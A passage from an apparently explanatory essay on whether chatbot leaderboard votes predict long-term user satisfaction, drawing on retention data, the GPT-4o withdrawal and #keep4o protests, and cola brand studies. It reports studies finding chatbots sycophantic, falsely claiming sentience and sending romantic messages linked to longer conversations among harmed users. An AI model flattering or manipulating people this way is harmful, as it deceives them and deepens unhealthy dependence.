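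The reason may be that memory seldom came up. The researchers found about one moment involving it in every 73 user messages. In 48 sessions where users referred to something they had said before, satisfaction was noticeably higher if the chatbot's reply showed that it remembered. So a chatbot's memory can matter a good deal to users when they need it but hardly affect their average rating over four months. A long trial gives people time to notice such qualities, but averaging their ratings may still hide the effect.

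### The same voters a month later

None of these studies began with a leaderboard vote. The obvious test would be to follow voters for several weeks and see whether they are happier with the model they voted for. No study linking leaderboard votes to the same voters' later satisfaction has turned up, although one may exist. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) propose that future research compare Arena scores with users' satisfaction over time.

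Comparing chatbots' average leaderboard scores with their average satisfaction ratings would not be enough to judge the votes. A survey of 388 chatbot users covered only seven chatbots, so the correlation between scores and satisfaction would have to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Satisfaction with a chatbot service also depends on its price, its interface and what it refuses to discuss, while Arena voters judge only answers. A weak correlation could mean that the votes are poor predictors, or that people were rating different things.

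A better test would randomly give each voter either the winner or the loser of their own vote for a month, without revealing which. Both models would be free and use the same interface. If people who got their winner were no more satisfied at the end than those who got their loser, the vote would have been a poor predictor of what people enjoy using. If they were more satisfied in the first week but not in the fourth, the vote would have predicted only their early reaction.

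Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, reliably detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 600 people in each group. Kirk and colleagues still found a lead of that size for warm chatbots after 20 sessions. Two models only a few points apart on Arena could well differ much less in satisfaction, and the trial would then need thousands of people.

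### People who keep using a chatbot

Developers already have records of who returns to a chatbot and how long they stay. These records cost less than collecting a month of ratings and can contain information that votes don't. On compar:IA, answer speed depended partly on how busy the model providers were. Chen and colleagues used this variation to study the effect of waiting in 324,029 conversations, comparing answers that took longer than usual for their length with answers that took less time.

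Among answers that appeared gradually, a longer wait had no detectable effect on the vote. This makes it more likely that Scale AI's voters preferred slower answers for their content, not for the wait. But when the first exchange on compar:IA took twice as long, visitors were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. Only 22 percent of visitors asked another question at all, so this was a relative drop of about 6 percent. The researchers found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies collected by WildChat, a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations.

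A vote doesn't measure a delay that affects both answers equally, because a voter who finds both models too slow can still choose one. Whether visitors ask another question does reflect the delay. Busy servers caused the delay, which was unrelated to what visitors wanted to know, so the questions they didn't ask were probably a real loss to them.

In ordinary use, it is harder to tell why someone didn't ask a second question. They may have left because the first answer was useless or because it solved their problem. A chatbot that explains a spreadsheet formula properly the first time will have shorter conversations than one that needs four attempts, so a developer who rewarded longer conversations could end up rewarding the worse explanation.

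A chatbot's number of users is also a poor measure of how much they like it. In the part of Awan and colleagues' survey that compared services, 67 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while about 25 percent had used Claude and about 25 percent had used DeepSeek, but satisfaction ratings for the three were statistically indistinguishable. Most respondents used more than one chatbot, so many ChatGPT users also used a rival. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums, where people who know only one chatbot are probably less common than elsewhere.

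The most serious problem is that people can keep using a chatbot while it harms them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. They contained 391,562 messages, counting both sides, or about 20,600 per person on average.

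A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own on a sample. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. In about 21 percent, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

These 19 people are not typical users, since the researchers looked for cases of harm. The study also had no comparison group. The results therefore don't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether the romantic messages kept people talking. People who were already deeply involved may have had longer conversations and brought up romance more often. But messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation, so a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations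 could end up teaching it to send more such messages.

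## Attachment to a familiar model

A company comparing two recipes has good reason to use a blind test, which leaves out people's habits and their history with a product. But when a company withdraws a product, those habits and that history are part of what its customers lose.

### Cola with the label showing

In 2004, McClure and colleagues ran a brain-imaging study of 67 people who said they preferred either Coke or Pepsi. When they chose between the two drinks blind, they split evenly. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, a review of influences on food choice other than the food itself, reports that these choices did not correlate significantly with the preferences people had stated. When the researchers revealed the brands, Coke's name made people like Coke more, but Pepsi's name had no such effect. Coke's name also increased activity in the hippocampus, a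 brain region important for memory.

The review concludes from the mismatch that brand images largely determine people's everyday choices. The result doesn't establish this, because people who can't tell two sips apart will choose more or less at random, even if they have good reasons for preferring one cola when they drink a whole can. The effect of the label is more convincing evidence of brand influence, since people's preferences changed when they learned the name.

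Koenigs and Tranel tested the Coke label again in 2008, with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. McClure and colleagues had found that activity there reflected people's blind choices. The label did not change the patients' preferences, so brands may influence taste through this region. But damage there can also affect emotions and decisions in general, so the region probably isn't specific to brands.

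Kühn and Gallinat (2013), in *Does Taste Matter?*, gave people the same mixture of Coca-Cola, Pepsi and a lesser-known cola each time, but announced it under different brand names. A brain area involved in reward responded more strongly when people expected a leading brand. The effect was larger in people who seldom drank cola, perhaps because they had less experience to go on. If the same is true of chatbots, a model's name should matter less to someone who has used it every day for a year than to a newcomer. The comparison is tentative because the difference was in brain activity, not in how much people said they liked the drink.

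### A model withdrawn and restored

GPT-4o became available in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that no model since the original ChatGPT had been the default for longer. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the older models for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

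Users began protesting within hours. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, whereas Coca-Cola had taken 79 days to bring back its old drink. Altman said the company would watch how many subscribers used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

A blind test also favoured OpenAI. Arena added GPT-5 to its leaderboard on launch day, and it ranked first for text and coding, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests*. By October, its lead over GPT-4o had gone. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* then gave the latest GPT-4o 1,440 points and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 1,437, so voters would choose GPT-4o over GPT-5 about 50.4 percent of the time.

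These scores are poor evidence that voters tired of GPT-5, because OpenAI used the name for several models. GPT-5 Chat, the version that answered without reasoning first, was tenth on the same October list. *SEAL Showdown*, Scale AI's report on GPT-5's results on the company's own leaderboard, gives the opposite order. With style control, GPT-5 Chat shared first place, while the reasoning version came 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high.

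ChatGPT used an automatic switch to choose between versions of GPT-5, and the switch broke for part of the first day. Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, complained in a comment quoted by Willison that people asking GPT-5 sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within one conversation. As with Llama 4, the model people were using wasn't necessarily the one that had scored well on the leaderboard.

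### Two blind comparisons with GPT-4o

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, compared the chat versions of the two models soon after the launch. It paid 490 people to write personal prompts, such as venting about a problem or asking for sensitive advice, and to judge the two anonymous answers. In 850 conversations, they preferred GPT-4o 48 percent of the time and GPT-5 43 percent, with 9 percent ties, which gives GPT-4o a lead of about 19 points on the leaderboard's scale.

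If people liked the models equally and the conversations were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight, yet the company calls this a clear preference. The company also left out mathematics, science and other subjects on which GPT-5 might have done better.

The evaluators found some degree of sycophancy in 9 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2 percent of GPT-5's. They thought GPT-4o sounded more human, though they marked down more than half of both models' answers for sounding robotic. GPT-5 was better at inviting people to continue the conversation, but it tended to use the same formula each time. One evaluator felt GPT-4o responded like a friend who understood their emotional state, while another wanted practical advice and found the reassurance excessive.

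The other comparison ran on an anonymous developer's website, where visitors could judge 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers and then see which model they had favoured. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. The article gives no total. People may also have been more likely to post a result that surprised them or supported their side of the argument.

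To keep the test blind, the developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting. This also removed much of the difference that users were arguing about. Someone who liked GPT-4o's long, enthusiastic replies would not have seen them in the test.

The two comparisons favored different models, each by no more than a modest majority. These results are compatible with a fierce protest, because many people may have had no strong opinion while some of those who preferred GPT-4o cared a great deal. The evaluators and visitors also judged answers without the months of conversation that had led many of the protesters to value the model.

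### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and most fitted none of the study's categories. One user had named their chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to their business.

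Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 percent against 15 percent). They were not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that being forced to switch helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the association partly reflects overlap between the two measures, because complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

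Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts into Wu's categories. It labeled 22,879 of them as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
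| Conversational style or quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

These figures describe the campaign better than they describe ChatGPT's users. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, and a few determined supporters could write many of the posts. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, about ten posts per account.

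*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, uses research on AI companions to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Grief clearly played a part, but the posts don't support such a sharp division between the two. A person can be attached to a model because of how it writes, and in Wu's data nearly a third of the posts that gave a reason mentioned the model's style or answers. The Japanese and English comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include one from a user who had cried all morning over losing a friend and another complaining that the new model contradicted itself.

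GPT-5 also behaved differently. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had deliberately made it less effusive and cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. Blind evaluators could detect some of this change in a single pair of answers, but a user who talked to the model every day would have noticed it repeatedly and might have minded it more.

Faults at the launch probably made the first days worse, especially for people whose questions went to a weak version of GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose working routines broke and others who blamed poor answers on the hidden choice of model. But the switch that chose the model failed for part of one day, which can't explain a campaign that lasted months. Wu found the most posts around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, long after OpenAI had repaired the switch.

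New Coke's opponents began protesting before they had tasted the new drink, whereas ChatGPT's users could often try GPT-5 within hours, so their complaints contain more evidence about the replacement itself. The service also kept its name and most of its interface, so habits formed around the website can't explain much of the reaction. People objected mainly to talking with a different model and to having had no say in the change.

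### The users who stay

If people grow attached to a chatbot, those who have used it longest should like it most. Awan and colleagues surveyed 139 ChatGPT users and found a weak relationship between length of use and satisfaction, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Length of use was therefore associated with only about 3 percent of the variation in satisfaction ranks.

Even this small association may not come from growing attachment. Awan and colleagues warn of survivorship bias, since dissatisfied users may already have left. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot, and 60 of them rate it 4 out of 5 while 40 rate it 2. The average is 3.2. If half of the unhappy users leave within a year and nobody changes their rating, the remaining users' average is 3.5. Long-standing users would then appear more satisfied than new ones in a survey.

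Ratings differed much more by which chatbot people had used first. Those who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who had come from another chatbot gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think the first group may have formed their expectations around ChatGPT and judged other chatbots against it. Some of the second group may have tried ChatGPT for a particular task and disliked it while still using their original chatbot, since 82 percent of respondents with complete answers used at least two.

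The survey took place in late 2025 and asked about ChatGPT as a whole. A person who had used it for 18 months would have talked to several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 or both. Their satisfaction could reflect an attachment to the service that continued after the model changed. To measure attachment to GPT-4o, researchers would have had to survey the same people before and after August 2025, including those who stopped using ChatGPT.

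### One user in a thousand

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that business, enterprise and education customers could keep it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

When Coca-Cola's customers could buy both New Coke and the original, the original quickly outsold it, but hardly anyone was using GPT-4o six months after it came back. This is the biggest difference between the two cases. The simplest interpretation is that the protesters were a tiny minority, and nearly everyone else was content with the newer models or soon got used to them.

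However, the 0.1 percent figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it for paying users, but the percentage covers all users, most of whom may never have had the option. If one user in 20 had access, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose. Those users also had to select GPT-4o themselves, while old Coke was on the same shelf as the new one. From September 2025, people who chose GPT-4o couldn't be sure of getting it, because ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional.

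The alternatives to GPT-4o had also changed. OpenAI says that requests for GPT-4o's warmth and help with creative work influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 by January. Some people who wanted GPT-4o restored in August may have found a later model just as good. Their switch would then be weak evidence about whether they had been right to prefer GPT-4o to the first GPT-5.

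OpenAI could have separated the effect of the name from that of the behaviour by giving long-standing users either model under either name for a few weeks, much as the brandy testers swapped the bottles. If people missed GPT-4o only when the screen showed the name GPT-5, the name would be the likely reason; if they missed it under both names, the reason would probably be how the model behaved. Outside researchers can no longer run this test with the last version of GPT-4o that people used, because OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service on 17 February 2026 and, according to Wu, has not released a fixed copy.

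### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Chatbot votes, like choices in a taste test, don't record how much people care. If 90 people find GPT-5 slightly better and 10 would be miserable without GPT-4o, GPT-5 wins by 90 to 10, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a lead of 382 points. The lead would be the same if the 90 cared passionately and the 10 hardly noticed a difference. More votes would make the score more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect how strongly people feel.

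If feelings could be added up across people, a minority would outweigh the majority when its members cared enough more. With m as the minority's share and s as how many times more strongly its average member feels, this happens when

$$s > \frac{1-m}{m}$$

| Share of people in the minority | How many times more strongly they must feel |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

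In Coca-Cola's blind tests, 45 percent of tasters preferred the old recipe. If their preference was about a fifth stronger than that of the other tasters, the change would do more harm than good, and many people evidently cared much more than that. The same argument is harder to make for GPT-4o. If its supporters really were one user in a thousand, each would have to lose about a thousand times as much as another user gained for its removal to do more harm than good. But most other users weren't using the model, so they gained little directly from its removal, apart from whatever OpenAI did with the effort it saved.

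Researchers can't simply add up people's feelings, so the table is only a guide. Testers can still learn more than they would from a vote. Surge AI's evaluators could rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than another, though the company's headline figures count all three alike. Even a rating of "much better" doesn't measure how much someone would mind losing a model. To learn that, a company has to ask people how they would feel if it took the model away, as Coca-Cola did about its drink in its 1982 survey, or what they would give up to keep it.

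Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price of their plan rose by a quarter. Forty-four percent said they would keep the plan, 20 percent would switch to a competitor, and 15 percent would stop using AI tools altogether. The rest would move to a cheaper plan. Satisfaction ratings alone wouldn't show these differences, although people may not do what they predict if the price does rise.

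People can feel strongly about a product that isn't good for them. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A novelist who has lost a working method and a lonely person who has come to depend on constant praise may protest equally loudly, but a company would have good reason to treat their complaints differently.
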